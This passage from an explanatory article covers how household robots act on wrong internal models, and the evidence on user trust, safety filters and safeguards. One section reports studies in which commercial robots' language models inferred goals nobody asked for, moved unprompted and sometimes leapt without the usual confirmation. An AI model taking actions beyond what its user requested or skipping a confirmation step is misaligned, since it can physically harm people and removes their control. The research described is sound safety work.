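Here $a_t$ is the action at time $t$, and ε is the largest difference that still counts as a match. The resulting *counterfactual demonstration* shows what the robot would have done if, for example, the mug had been ceramic. The user then says whether the material should matter. If it shouldn't, DFA makes copies of the user's demonstration with many different mug materials and retrains the robot on them.

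In a pilot study, Peng and colleagues asked five people to list everything that mattered for a simulated robot's task. None did better than chance, which suggests that people need help with this. Two listed too much because they weren't sure what would affect the robot. Three listed too little because they didn't imagine that the scene could change, for example that the robot might have to put something on an object other than the pan in front of them.

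In the main study, 20 people each completed 12 tasks diagnosing failures across three simulated settings, giving 240 responses in total. They identified the cause significantly more accurately with the counterfactual demonstrations than from the robot's behaviour alone (p < 0.001 in every setting). The improvement was largest in the robot-arm setting, where objects could have any of 29 shapes and 81 colours. The paper describes this as a comparison between separate groups, but also says participants answered before and after seeing the counterfactual. If the same people answered twice, a second look at the failure may account for part of the improvement.

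The researchers also checked whether participants could tell when a difference *should* matter. If the task was to go to the blue object, for example, the robot shouldn't learn to ignore colour. Participants got this right 79% of the time. Mistakes like the other 21% could be serious in a kitchen. If a robot hesitates to microwave a steel bowl because it has seen only glass ones, and the user says the material doesn't matter, DFA would create training examples of steel bowls going into the microwave.

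DFA needs a list of the concepts that might matter and a program that can edit them in the image. It searches the possible edits one by one, which would take too long in a cluttered room. In the study, a program supplied the demonstrations that a user would have to give at home. Image editing has improved greatly since 2023, but it can't help with properties that aren't visible, such as whether a bag is empty. FLEX, the 2026 method for correcting features with words, avoids image editing but relies on the user to notice what is wrong.

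### Letting users see what the robot has recorded

A robot can't report an error it hasn't detected, but a user may spot it if she can see what the robot has recorded. Frijns and colleagues tested this in their museum study. Each of 31 participants arranged six workshop objects on shelves three times. The robot reported their positions once by speech, once as a picture on its tablet and once in both ways.

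The robot scanned the shelves 122 times, and 58 of the scans had at least one error, usually a missed object. Participants correctly judged whether there was an error in 90.3% of the 93 sessions, including 12 in which they reported only other problems, such as faulty speech recognition.

Five of the nine misjudgements came after the robot reported by speech alone. In one of these sessions, the robot left out three objects, but the participant confirmed that its report was correct, perhaps because everything it did say was true. Most participants (23) preferred speech and picture together, seven preferred the picture alone, and one preferred speech alone.

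Noticing an error didn't always lead people to correct it. In 31 sessions participants correctly identified the robot's errors on the questionnaire, but in seven of those they had told the robot that everything was right. A robot that relied on those seven answers would have kept the wrong positions. These participants may have been polite or in a hurry, and little depended on their answers because the robot never had to move the objects.

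A list of positions is also easy to check against a shelf. The user in the hallway could probably spot an entry that calls her paper bag a solid obstacle. The problem with the steel bowl is harder to spot, because she would have to read through the robot's rules and think of the one that is missing.

### Why users need to see the robot fail

Researchers often introduce people to a robot by showing it do the same task well many times. According to Zewe, Booth and her co-authors argue that this teaches people too little. They rely on the *variation theory* of learning, which holds that people grasp a concept by seeing what changes and what stays the same. They recommend showing users the robot working in different surroundings and making mistakes, so that users learn what it can't do. A user who has watched a robot heat ten glass bowls of soup can't tell from that what it will do with a steel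 one. They based this recommendation on theory and a review of earlier studies, and Booth still planned to test it in experiments.

In a study by Frijns and colleagues, participants looked for the robot's limits without being asked. Nobody hid an object behind another in the first round, but participants did so four times in the second and five times in the third. Eleven participants said in interviews that they had been testing the robot, and one compared making the task harder to teaching a child. Frijns and colleagues call the resulting errors *productive failures* because the errors improve the user's understanding, and recommend that designers allow for them where the risk is low.

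Users can also draw the wrong conclusion from a single failure. One participant forgot to put the soldering tin on the shelf and left it beside the cupboard. The robot still reported it as on the shelf because the researchers had defined the shelf area slightly too wide. The participant concluded instead that the robot always looks for the same six objects and assumes they are there. Moving the tin to another room and scanning again would probably have corrected this belief.

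Users can run this kind of test safely with an empty bag in a hallway. They should unplug the microwave before testing whether a robot knows about metal.

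## Effects on trust and safety in studies and in deployed robots

A user who is wrong about what a robot knows may trust it too much and leave it alone with a pan on the stove, or trust it too little and ignore a correct warning or switch off a safeguard that would have prevented a fire. *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) gives two examples from home care. In one, a person asks a robot with a failing sensor to carry a hot drink. In the other, a person doubts the robot and refuses to take her medicine when it reminds her.

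### The cost of each mistake

Suppose a fire that the user could have prevented is 1,000 times as bad for her as staying in the kitchen while the robot cooks. Staying is worthwhile if the chance of such a fire is above 1 in 1,000. If the real chance is 1 in 200 but she thinks it is 1 in 10,000, she leaves, and the expected harm is five times as bad as staying. If the real chance is 1 in 10,000 but she thinks it is 1 in 200, she stays to avoid an expected harm that is only a tenth as bad as staying. Too much trust is the worse mistake here, because with too little she loses at most the time she spends watching.

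Losing trust in a safeguard can do much more harm. At the error rates given earlier for Gemini 3 Pro, a safeguard in the home would block about 45 safe actions and two dangerous ones a day, so about 96% of its interruptions would be needless. If the user switched it off because of these false alarms, the robot would carry out the two dangerous actions a day that the safeguard would have blocked. None of the experiments described below measured how often people switch off safeguards, so the risk is plausible, but there is no good evidence about its size.

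### Following a robot that makes mistakes

For *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Salem and colleagues invited 40 people, one at a time, to a house at the University of Hertfordshire, supposedly to have lunch with a friend. The friend was out, and a robot received them instead. The robot worked properly for some participants, but for others it carried out the wrong selection and sometimes drove in the wrong direction. It then asked participants to do four odd things: throw away the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop, and log in with a password it supplied.

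Participants rated the faulty robot as significantly less trustworthy, but they were about as willing to do what it asked. Of the 40 participants, 27 poured the juice into the plant. Their willingness to comply did depend significantly on whether they could undo the effects of a request. With about 20 people in each group, only a compliance gap of roughly 30 percentage points or more would have been statistically significant, so the experiment may have missed a smaller effect of the robot's faults.

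The participants' explanations also make the result harder to interpret. Salem and colleagues report that 26 said they had simply followed instructions, six expressed regret, and eight mentioned that they were in an experiment or wouldn't normally act that way. Some regarded the robot as an extension of the researchers, so they may have trusted the university more than the robot.

A robot's faults may not lower people's opinion of it in every setting. *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (2017) reports that faulty instructions had no significant effect on how people perceived a robot in a manufacturing task.

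In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) put people under more pressure. A robot led each participant to a meeting room. In some runs it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot, controlled by a hidden researcher, pointed towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit the participant had come in through.

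*In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (Georgia Tech Research Institute, 2016) describes a study of 42 volunteers, most of them students. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot during the emergency, including the half who had just seen it guide them badly. When the robot made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself, people questioned it, but some still followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

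Thirteen people is a small group, though. Even if one in five people would refuse to follow a robot that had guided them badly, there would be about a 5% chance that all 13 would follow it. The time pressure may also matter, because people in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

A follow-up, *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), tested 112 people and reports that 95.28% followed a robot to a more distant, less familiar exit. That percentage fits 101 out of 106, so it apparently excludes six people. Following a robot may be sensible if it has given no reason for doubt, so the figure measures obedience more than excessive trust.

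Unlike the people in the smoke, Salem and colleagues' participants were in no hurry, yet most of them went along with a robot they had rated as unreliable. So a user who says she doesn't trust her robot will not necessarily supervise it more closely, even if she is heating soup and has time to look at the bowl.

### Clumsiness costs a robot more trust than a wrong plan

Salem and colleagues' faulty robot both misread its instructions and moved badly, so their experiment can't show which kind of failure mattered. Violette, Wu and colleagues came closer to separating failures of knowledge from failures of skill in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026). They showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic water bottle in the bin.

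Before each video, participants bet $2 of their pay on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers counted confidence in the robot as positive and confidence in the coin as negative, which gave a score from −5 to 5. The table shows how much the average score changed after participants saw one failure.

| What the robot did | Kind of failure | Change in score |
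|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle because its gripper stayed shut | Skill | −3.40 |
| Froze beside the bottle, then gave up | Lost the plan partway | −2.46 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | Wrong plan | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | Wrong plan | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | Wrong plan | +0.19 |

The robot that threw away a thermos lost no trust, although most owners would rather find the bottle still on the table than their thermos in the rubbish. Some participants evidently gave the robot credit for moving well. Others didn't notice the mistake. Of those who saw the thermos go into the bin, 42% thought the robot had succeeded. Users can therefore miss representation misalignment, because a robot that acts smoothly on a wrong belief looks competent until someone checks what it did.

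The evidence that the kinds of failure differ is weak. The probability of seeing differences this large by chance was 3.4%, or 6.8% after correcting for the number of tests. The gap between the stuck gripper and the marker pen is 1.72 points with a standard error of about 1.2, so it could easily be chance, but the gap between the gripper and the thermos is about three times its standard error.

A person controlled the robot arm in every video, so no robot actually held a wrong belief. Participants bet only on whether the robot would complete one task, so the score combines their trust in its knowledge with their trust in its skill. Separating the two would take an experiment in which people rated knowledge and skill separately after each kind of failure.

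Trust recovered quickly. After two more videos in which the robot succeeded, 95% of participants bet on it with a confidence of at least 3. This recovery is reasonable after a gripper failure, because two good grips are some evidence that the gripper works. It would be a mistake if the robot had microwaved a steel bowl and then succeeded twice with glass ones, because those successes would not show that it handles steel correctly.

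In a construction study, *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 90% of participants would give the robot another chance after one failure, but only 63% after two. *A matter of consequences* reports on 154 people who responded to an interactive story and six who met a physical robot repeatedly over three weeks. Errors damaged trust most when they came early and had severe consequences. A robot that starts a fire in its first week may therefore lose its owner's trust even in the chores it does well.

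### What people make of success rates

Developers usually summarise a robot's performance as the percentage of attempts that succeed. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, tested whether this figure helps people decide what to let a robot do at home. They recruited 112 people online and excluded 11. The remaining 101 each judged 16 tasks, such as moving a can out of a refrigerator, using different combinations of success rates and descriptions of typical failures. They then watched a real attempt at each task.

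People felt more comfortable with robots that had higher success rates. But when participants were most confident that the robot would succeed, its estimated success rate averaged only about 76%. A robot that cleared the table once a day at that rate would fail about seven times a month. Sheidlower and colleagues treat this as a possible sign of too much trust, but it is not conclusive because "strongly agree" on a questionnaire does not correspond to a specific probability.

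The robot's estimated success rate helped people predict the outcome, and with it they were right 61.9% of the time. However, the robots succeeded in about 66% of attempts on average, and the researchers chose successes and failures in proportion to the real rates. Somebody who always predicted success would therefore have done slightly better. (The researchers counted "neutral" answers as predictions of failure, which may have lowered the participants' score.)

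A success rate also leaves out what happens when the robot fails. Two robots that succeed 90% of the time look equally good even if one fails by leaving the soup in the fridge and the other by setting fire to the microwave. In the online study, 63% of participants found the robot's own prediction of how it might fail useful, and 71% found descriptions of real failures on similar tasks useful. The researchers also questioned 14 people who watched a real robot arm put soup cans on a shelf. One wanted to know whether a failure would damage anything or hurt anyone, and another was worried about a ceramic floor.

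For *A Taxonomy of Domestic Robot Failure Outcomes* (2024), Cameron, Castle-Green and colleagues held four workshops at the University of Nottingham. They asked nine robotics experts and 16 members of the public what they thought would go wrong with an imaginary robot that loads and unloads a dishwasher. The participants came up with 44 failures and placed each on a chart of likelihood and impact. The researchers then scored both from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two scores.

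Some failures of knowledge scored higher than physical failures. Failing to tell clean dishes from dirty ones scored 16, and washing the wrong thing through the robot's own fault scored 11.3, while being unable to grip objects scored 8 and breaking dishes scored 7.3. However, failing to tell different dishes apart also scored only 7.3. People may therefore worry about what a robot knows when they discuss it in advance, yet overlook a failure of knowledge in a video of a robot that moves well.

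These scores are opinions about a hypothetical robot, and several come from a single workshop. Multiplying likelihood by impact also obscures rare disasters. For example, an electrical failure scored 5, the same as stacking the dishes badly. The participants blamed the user for only one of the 44 failures, in which the user left something like a phone beside the dishwasher and let the robot wash it. No participant listed a failure in which a user trusts the robot with something it doesn't understand.

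### What has happened in homes

The best-known accidents involve robot vacuums. In 2015, emergency workers in Changwon, South Korea, freed a woman whose robot vacuum had caught her hair while she slept on the floor. The vacuum presumably had no category for a person lying down or for hair attached to a person, but this is inferred from the accident, not from its software.

In 2016, a man in Arkansas wrote a widely shared account of how his Roomba had run into his puppy's mess overnight and spread it through the house. In 2021, the Roomba's maker, iRobot, released a model with a camera that recognises pet waste, and promised to replace machines that failed to avoid it in their first year. Judging by this fix, the earlier machine probably could not distinguish pet waste from ordinary dirt.

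Humanoid robots for homes are harder to assess because a person may be controlling them. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for its home humanoid, NEO. In an early test by a journalist, a remote operator controlled the robot while it fetched water and loaded a dishwasher. Any mistake in that test could have been the operator's, so such demonstrations provide little evidence of what the robot itself represents.

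Sometimes the maker discloses the gap, as Hello Robot does in its *Robot Safety Guide* for the Stretch RE1, a wheeled research robot with a telescoping arm. Its sensors detect a drop but don't stop its wheels, so it can drive down a flight of stairs. The cause is established in this case, and better perception alone would not fix it.

The guide also warns that the robot could turn a stove knob and release gas. It tells users not to run the robot unless an experienced person is present and attentive, and says the robot is not certified for home use by consumers. These warnings describe possible accidents, not reported ones.

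### Robots that act on requests nobody made

In *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial robots in a laboratory: Unitree's G1 humanoid and Go2 robot dog, AgiBot's X2 and Booster's K1. In robots like these, a large language model interprets what the user says, and a smaller execution model turns its output into movement. The robot can lose the user's intent at either step.

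Let $I_U$ be the intent the user expressed, $I_L$ the intent the language model inferred, and $I_S$ the intent the execution model acted on. The robot does what the user wanted when all three match. Huang and colleagues describe three ways they can differ.

- **Translation misalignment** ($I_U = I_L \neq I_S$): The language model understands the user, but the execution model doesn't interpret its output correctly. In one test, a user asked for computer code that mentioned a punch. The language model treated this as text, but the G1 threw a real punch.
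- **Intent misinterpretation** ($I_U \neq I_L \approx I_S$): The language model mistakes a statement for a request. For example, the user mentions a place and the robot starts walking.
- **Hallucinated intent completion** ($I_U \neq I_L \approx I_S$): The language model understands the words but adds a goal of its own. A remark about music, for example, can lead the robot to dance.

Translation misalignment is an example of what Sinha and colleagues call reasoning-action misalignment. Its cause is fairly well established for the Unitree robots, because Huang and colleagues reverse engineered the robots' software. They found that the translation can rely on matching text patterns, which may not distinguish an action that someone mentions from one that someone wants.

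The other two categories are harder to tell apart. They have the same formula, and the paper's example of both is a robot that sets off after hearing the name of a place. Deciding between them means judging whether the language model misunderstood the sentence or understood it and then did more than it should have.

Huang and colleagues counted 78 cases of translation misalignment, 70 of intent misinterpretation and 1,240 of hallucinated completion. Nearly half of the total came from robots in which the researchers had replaced the usual planner with Gemini Robotics ER 2, Google DeepMind's planning model. The table gives some of the counts.

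| Robot and setting | Translation | Misinterpretation | Hallucinated completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 | 3 | 6 | 142 |
| Unitree G1 with Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 32 | 22 | 445 |
| Booster K1, "Alien" personality | 0 | 5 | 135 |
| Booster K1, "Ella" personality | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AgiBot X2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two rows for the K1 describe the same robot with the same 19 actions. A buyer might choose a personality for fun without realising that it can also affect how often the robot moves unprompted. Agreement between the two models was little protection, because in about 94% of failures they roughly agreed with each other and were wrong about the user.

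These counts show that the failures exist and which kinds the researchers' program found most often, but an owner can't use them to estimate how often her own robot will make unrequested movements. Unlike someone chatting with a robot at home, the program was searching for inputs that would cause such movements. It made more than 130,000 attempts and concentrated on the approaches that worked.

An unrequested movement can also bypass a safety check. The Go2 normally asks for confirmation before it leaps forward, but in some tests it leapt without asking because the language model had not detected a dangerous request.

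### Why incident reports don't give a failure rate

Incident reports alone can't establish a failure rate, which also requires the number of times robots did the same thing without trouble. Ten reports of scorched microwaves would be alarming if 1,000 robots were in use, but much less so if a million were. Unusual accidents also attract more attention than common ones, so the reports can overrepresent them.

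Many failures go unreported because nobody notices them. The participants who thought the thermos video showed a success would have had no reason to complain until they wanted their thermos. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, software commands on the G1 triggered 1,783 actions, but a motion-capture system could observe only 831 of them. In 855 cases the robot received a command it couldn't carry out, such as walking while it was sitting down, and an owner would have seen nothing happen.

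Incident reports also tend to describe the damage but not its cause. If a robot started a fire by microwaving steel, investigators would need its records to find out whether it failed to detect the steel or had no rule against microwaving it, and some robots keep no records that people can read.

A lack of reports is weak evidence of safety too. If a robot completes $n$ independent runs without an accident, the highest accident rate that is still reasonably compatible with this record solves

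$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 meals without an accident, the accident rate could still be as high as about 1%. This limit applies only to meals like those 300, heated in the same kinds of bowl.

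## Safeguards for when the robot's model is wrong

Safely microwaving three hundred meals in glass bowls reveals little about how a robot will handle a steel one, so designers add safeguards that should prevent harm even when the robot's model is wrong. But each safeguard relies on some part of that model or on the user, and it fails if what it relies on is wrong. For example, a safeguard that catches bad plans may not stop the robot from microwaving a steel bowl that it has recorded as ceramic.

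### Asking for help

A robot can avoid some mistakes by asking its user what she means. The hard part is deciding when to ask, because the robot will sometimes guess wrong if it never asks but is little help if it asks about everything. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) proposed KnowNo, an early method for making this decision.

A language model first lists four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The language model then picks one by letter, and the probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that option. Language models can be very confident and still wrong, so KnowNo uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical technique that sets a confidence threshold from past performance.

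People first mark the correct option in $N$ example situations. Each example gets an error score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option. The program sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

$$k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil,$$

where ε (epsilon) is the failure rate the user will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score $\hat q$. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least $1-\hat q$. If exactly one remains, the robot acts on it, and otherwise it asks. As long as new situations resemble the examples statistically, the correct option is among those it keeps with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$.

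Suppose there are nine examples, and the model's confidence in the correct option is 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. If the user accepts a 20% failure rate, $k$ is 8. The eighth-smallest error score is 0.70, so the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.30. The user then says "Place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter.

| Confidence in the plastic bowl | Confidence in the metal bowl | What the robot does |
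|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.35 | Asks which bowl |
| 0.80 | 0.12 | Uses the plastic bowl |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | Uses the metal bowl |

If the user accepts only 10% failures, the threshold falls to 0.10. The robot then asks when its confidence is 0.80 and 0.12, but it still microwaves the metal bowl without asking when it is confidently wrong. (With nine examples and a 5% limit, $k$ would be 10, so the robot would have to keep every option and always ask.)

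The two bowls come from Ren and colleagues' tests, which treat the request as ambiguous and count only the plastic bowl as safe. The paper doesn't separately report how often the robot got this request right. The language model also received a written list that named the materials. In the soup example there is only one bowl, so the request has one obvious meaning and may not prompt the robot to ask a question. If a user answered "the metal one", KnowNo would act on that answer, because it treats users' answers as correct.

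On a real mobile robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo chose an acceptable action in 87% of trials, against a target of 85%, and asked for help in 67%. Without help, the same language model chose an acceptable action in 62%. A simpler threshold method achieved the same planning success but asked in 81% of trials. KnowNo compensates for a poorly calibrated language model by asking more often. When the researchers substituted GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, KnowNo still met its target but asked for help 86% of the time.

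The guarantee is an average, though, so a microwave fire counts the same as fetching the wrong drink. The kitchen tests drew equally on seven types of request, only one of which was about unsafe actions. A robot could get every unsafe request wrong and everything else right, and still succeed about 86% of the time. Nothing suggests this happened, but the guarantee would not have prevented it. A household robot would need a stricter limit for dangerous requests, set with examples of them.

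Somebody also has to provide the examples, and labelling 400 of them took about an hour and a half for single actions and four hours for tasks with several steps. Ren and colleagues imagine a robot collecting them from its user at home. The guarantee would no longer hold if the user's requests later changed, for instance because a relative with other habits moved in.

A later method, *LBAP* (2024), builds on KnowNo by also considering whether each action is feasible, so that the robot's confidence better matches its chance of success. The steel bowl fits in the microwave as well as a glass one does, so the feasibility check would help there only if it counted dangerous actions as infeasible.

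### How a safety filter works

A *safety filter* checks each proposed movement and changes or blocks it if it would break a stated constraint. It does this whether the movement comes from a language model, a learned policy or a person with a remote control.

Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a number $h$ that is positive where the robot is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The distance to the boundary is a simple choice. The filter looks for the movement $u$ that is closest to the proposed one, $u_{\text{nom}}$, without letting $h$ fall too quickly:

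$$\min_u \lVert u-u_{\text{nom}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad \frac{dh}{dt}\ge -\alpha h$$

If α is 0.25 per second, a robot 2 metres from the boundary may approach it at up to 0.5 metres per second. At 0.4 metres the limit is 0.1 metres per second, and at the boundary it is zero. If the planner proposes 0.3 metres per second, the filter does nothing until the robot is 1.2 metres away, then slows it down. The filter does not limit movement away from the boundary or along it.

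If $h$ describes the danger correctly and the robot moves as expected, the robot never crosses the boundary, however bad its plan is. Sinha and colleagues note that engineers have used such methods successfully on self-driving cars, drones and space robots. But the filter only enforces the boundary it is given. If that boundary leaves out the space above the laptop, the filter won't stop the robot from carrying coffee there.

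### From "no water over electronics" to a boundary

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a robot-arm filter that automatically creates such boundaries. It uses colour and depth images to make a 3D map of labelled objects. The filter then gives a language model a description of the scene, the name of the object in the gripper and the name of one object on the map. The model's output specifies where the held object must not go, whether the arm should be cautious near the mapped object, and whether it must avoid turning the held object. For a cup of water and a laptop, the outputs are "above", "caution" and "constrained rotation".

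The program turns "above the laptop" into a boundary by copying the laptop's measured points and moving the copy up beyond the arm's reach. It then fits a smooth shape around both sets of points, which closes off a column of space over the laptop. "Caution" makes the arm approach the boundary more slowly. In the earlier example, halving α would halve the permitted speed at every distance. If the arm is holding a dry sponge instead of water, it may pass straight over the laptop.

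Tsai and colleagues report that the same filter stopped a robot from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a spray can on a stove. Such a constraint can make the inside of the microwave off limits while the gripper holds the cup.

This constraint protects against a planner that ignores the danger, but not against a wrong label. The map gives each object the closest category on a fixed list, so even an unfamiliar object gets a label. If the map labels the held object only as a "bowl", the language model has no basis for keeping it out of the microwave. The constraint also depends on what the robot is holding. If someone has left a can in the microwave, the robot can still press start with an empty gripper, because it isn't carrying anything into a forbidden space.

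### Rules read from the camera image

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to robots moving through unfamiliar places. Its system, CORE, uses a vision-language model to generate rules from the camera image. The rules use four terms: on, near, around and between. For example, the robot is allowed to travel on the floor, but not around a wet-floor sign or between traffic cones, even though nothing blocks the gap between the cones.

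A second program finds these objects in the image and uses depth readings to place them on a grid with 20-centimetre cells. Each cell keeps a count of safe and unsafe readings, which gives

$$P(\text{safe})=\frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}}+n_{\text{unsafe}}}.$$

The robot may enter cells with a value of at least 0.5. A cell with six safe readings and four unsafe ones therefore counts as safe, so the map can omit a hazard that the model detects in only 40% of the readings.

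The researchers compared four filters in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. For each filter, the planner steered the robot towards a hazard in half of the 60 runs.

| Filter | Hazards avoided | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles only | 0% | 100% |
| Rules written before seeing the place | 16.6% | 93.3% |
| CORE | 93.3% | 96.6% |
| Correct rules supplied by a person | 96.6% | 100% |

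CORE was then tested on Spot, a four-legged robot, in 30 trials in a laboratory with people, desks and hazard signs. It succeeded in 26 trials, 13 of the 15 with a hazard and 13 of the 15 without. In one failure, it misread the situation and wrote a rule so strict that it blocked a safe path. The other three failures came from misplaced boundaries or misidentified objects. When a boundary was right, the filter always enforced it, so the errors came from the robot's representation and not from its control of movement. With only 15 hazardous trials, the true success rate when there is a hazard could plausibly be from about 60% to 98%.

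The vision-language model was also slow. It took 4.1 seconds on average to process a scene, and a robot moving at half a metre per second covers about 2 metres in that time. In some of the simulated failures, the model recognised the hazard too late. Leaving out its written reasoning cut the time to 2.8 seconds, but the model then correctly identified 61% of safe areas, down from 91%, and 77% of unsafe areas, down from 85%.

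Ravichandran and colleagues also calculate that the robot should complete at least 90% of its journeys safely. The calculation relies on how often the model detected hazards in 100 images from their own test settings, so the 90% figure wouldn't carry over to a home with other hazards.

### Constraints from the user's own words

Other filters enforce rules that the user sets. Ravichandran and colleagues describe methods that turn a sentence such as "stay away from the kitchen" into a region on the robot's map and then keep the robot out of it. One of these methods, published by Santos, Li, Peters, Bansal and Bajcsy in 2025, uses the user's feedback to update the constraints while the robot is working.

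CORE's results with correct rules supplied by a person suggest that this can work very well, at least in simulation. A user can add a rule the robot lacks, including a personal one that no AI model would predict, and the filter will enforce it even if the planner does not follow it. But this works only if the user knows about the danger and, unlike the woman with the soup, thinks to mention it.

Feedback can also remove protection. Tsai and colleagues argue that a robot should store its safety requirements, and who may change them, separately from its current task. If a homeowner has closed a room to the robot, a guest's request to fetch something from it shouldn't reopen the room. Storing the requirements separately doesn't help when the homeowner is mistaken, for example if she insists that the steel bowl is pottery.

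None of these filters would get the robot past the paper bag in the hallway. A filter can only restrict what the planner proposes, so it can't correct a robot that is already too cautious.

### Predicting spills and falling objects

Some hazards, such as spilling an open bag of sweets, have no clear boundary in space. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy therefore look for danger in the internal, or *latent*, representation of a predictive world model. A network learns from examples to give each state a score $\ell$, which is positive if all is well and negative if, say, the sweets have spilled. The filter then calculates

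$$V(z)=\min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(f(z,a))\right\}.$$

Here $z$ is the current state in the world model, and $f(z,a)$ is the state the model predicts after action $a$. $V$ is the worst score the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from now on. Suppose that after a fast lift the sweets are still in the bag, which scores 1, but will spill whatever the arm does next, which scores −1. $V$ for that state is −1, so the filter rejects the lift before anything spills.

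This kind of *latent safety filter* doesn't need anyone to write down what causes a spill, but it depends on the world model's predictions. The program that usually let the pan of wax overheat was a filter of this kind, and its camera couldn't detect heat. A world model trained without examples of sparks would be just as unreliable with the steel bowl.

*Predictive Semantic Safety* (Kim, Fradi et al., September 2026) presents a filter for hazards that are about to appear, such as a loose ceiling fixture above a clear floor. A vision-language model predicts that the fixture will fall and gives a range of possible times. A motion model uses this prediction to estimate the fixture's future positions, and conformal prediction adds a margin based on the errors in 1,000 earlier cases. For the objects and times it covers, the resulting region should contain the real object in at least 95% of similar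 cases. The filter then checks whether the robot could still brake without ending up in that region, and intervenes while that is still possible.

In one simulated run, a four-legged robot began braking 2.9 seconds before the fixture came loose, then walked around the debris. Without the prediction, it walked underneath and collided with the falling fixture. Across 150 simulated runs per method, which also included collapsing stacks and falling dominoes, the robot avoided collisions in 99.3% of runs with the new filter, compared with 43.3% for a filter that braked the same way but used only objects' current positions. Removing the conformal margin from the new filter lowered its rate to 98.7%, a difference of one run, so nearly all of the gain came from the prediction.

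Stopping counted as safe even if the robot never reached its goal, so these figures don't measure how useful the robot remained. Nobody has tested the method on a physical robot. It covers only objects on a list supplied in advance and assumes that the robot's movements don't affect them. That assumption excludes most household manipulation, since a robot that carries, pours or pulls things usually causes their motion.

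### Limits that need no understanding

Some limits hold even when the robot's model is wrong. A designer can cap the robot's speed, its force and the weight it lifts, and can keep it out of parts of the home. A robot that mistakes a sleeping person for a cushion still can't push harder than the cap allows. Speed limits are especially effective because kinetic energy, $\tfrac12 mv^2$, rises with the square of speed. A 20-kilogram robot has 10 joules at 1 metre per second and 2.5 joules at half that speed.

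A force limit could even help with the paper bag. With $\mu = 0.4$, the friction formula given earlier gives a force of about 0.2 newtons to slide an empty 50-gram bag and about 78 newtons to slide a 20-kilogram crate. A robot limited to 5 newtons could push gently against either one. Only the bag would move, so the robot wouldn't need to know in advance which object it was pushing. However, a half-kilogram box of eggs would also slide, at about 2 newtons, and might fall down the stairs.

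Force limits don't prevent a microwave fire because the oven supplies the energy. A 1-kilogram bowl of soup moving at 0.25 metres per second has about 0.03 joules of kinetic energy, while an 800-watt oven delivers 800 joules every second. The robot can open the door, put the bowl inside and press start without exceeding any limit on speed, force or weight.

Exclusion zones are more effective here. A robot that may not touch the microwave can't start a fire in it, although its user then has to heat her own soup. One compromise is to let the robot load the microwave but have her press start, which gives her a chance to notice the steel. Zones only work if the robot can track its own location, and a zone marked on a map won't move when someone moves the microwave to another counter.

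*ISO 13482* is the international safety standard for personal care robots. According to Tsai and colleagues, it addresses hazards to people and, where relevant, to domestic animals and property, when the robot is used as intended or in reasonably foreseeable ways. They cite the 2014 edition, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) confirmed in 2020. ISO normally reviews its standards every five years, so another review was due around 2025, and manufacturers should check for a newer edition.

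Heating soup is a foreseeable use, so a microwave fire seems to fall within the scope that Tsai and colleagues describe. But a standard can require a manufacturer to address a hazard without giving the robot the knowledge to recognise it. The 2014 edition also predates robots that plan with large language models.

### Safeguards that share a mistake

Using several of these safeguards at once helps only if they fail for different reasons. The table shows which safeguards would keep a robot from heating soup in a steel bowl, depending on what is wrong with the robot.

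| What is wrong | Asking for help | Semantic filter | Force limit | User presses start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner ignores the rule about metal | Only if it is unsure | Yes | No | If she notices the steel |
| The planner has no rule about metal | Only if it is unsure | If the filter's language model knows the rule | No | If she notices the steel |
| The robot has recorded the steel as ceramic | No | No | No | If she notices the steel |

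Suppose the robot has the wrong material on record for 5% of bowls. When the record is right, three checks each miss 10% of hazards for unrelated reasons, so all three miss the same hazard only once in 1,000 times. When the record is wrong, all three fail because they rely on it. Overall they miss about 5.1% of hazards, and a fourth check that used the same record would barely change this. Logic programs that check plans against written rules have the same weakness. The robot would do better to look at the bowl again from another angle or test the material.

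Tsai and colleagues also warn that a planner, a monitor and a controller can each work as designed and still rely on the same outdated model of the scene. Safeguards can also conflict. In the example of the lamp whose cord runs around the handle of a glass pitcher, an abrupt stop might protect the robot's arm but leave the cord pulled tight.

### The argument for open-world safety

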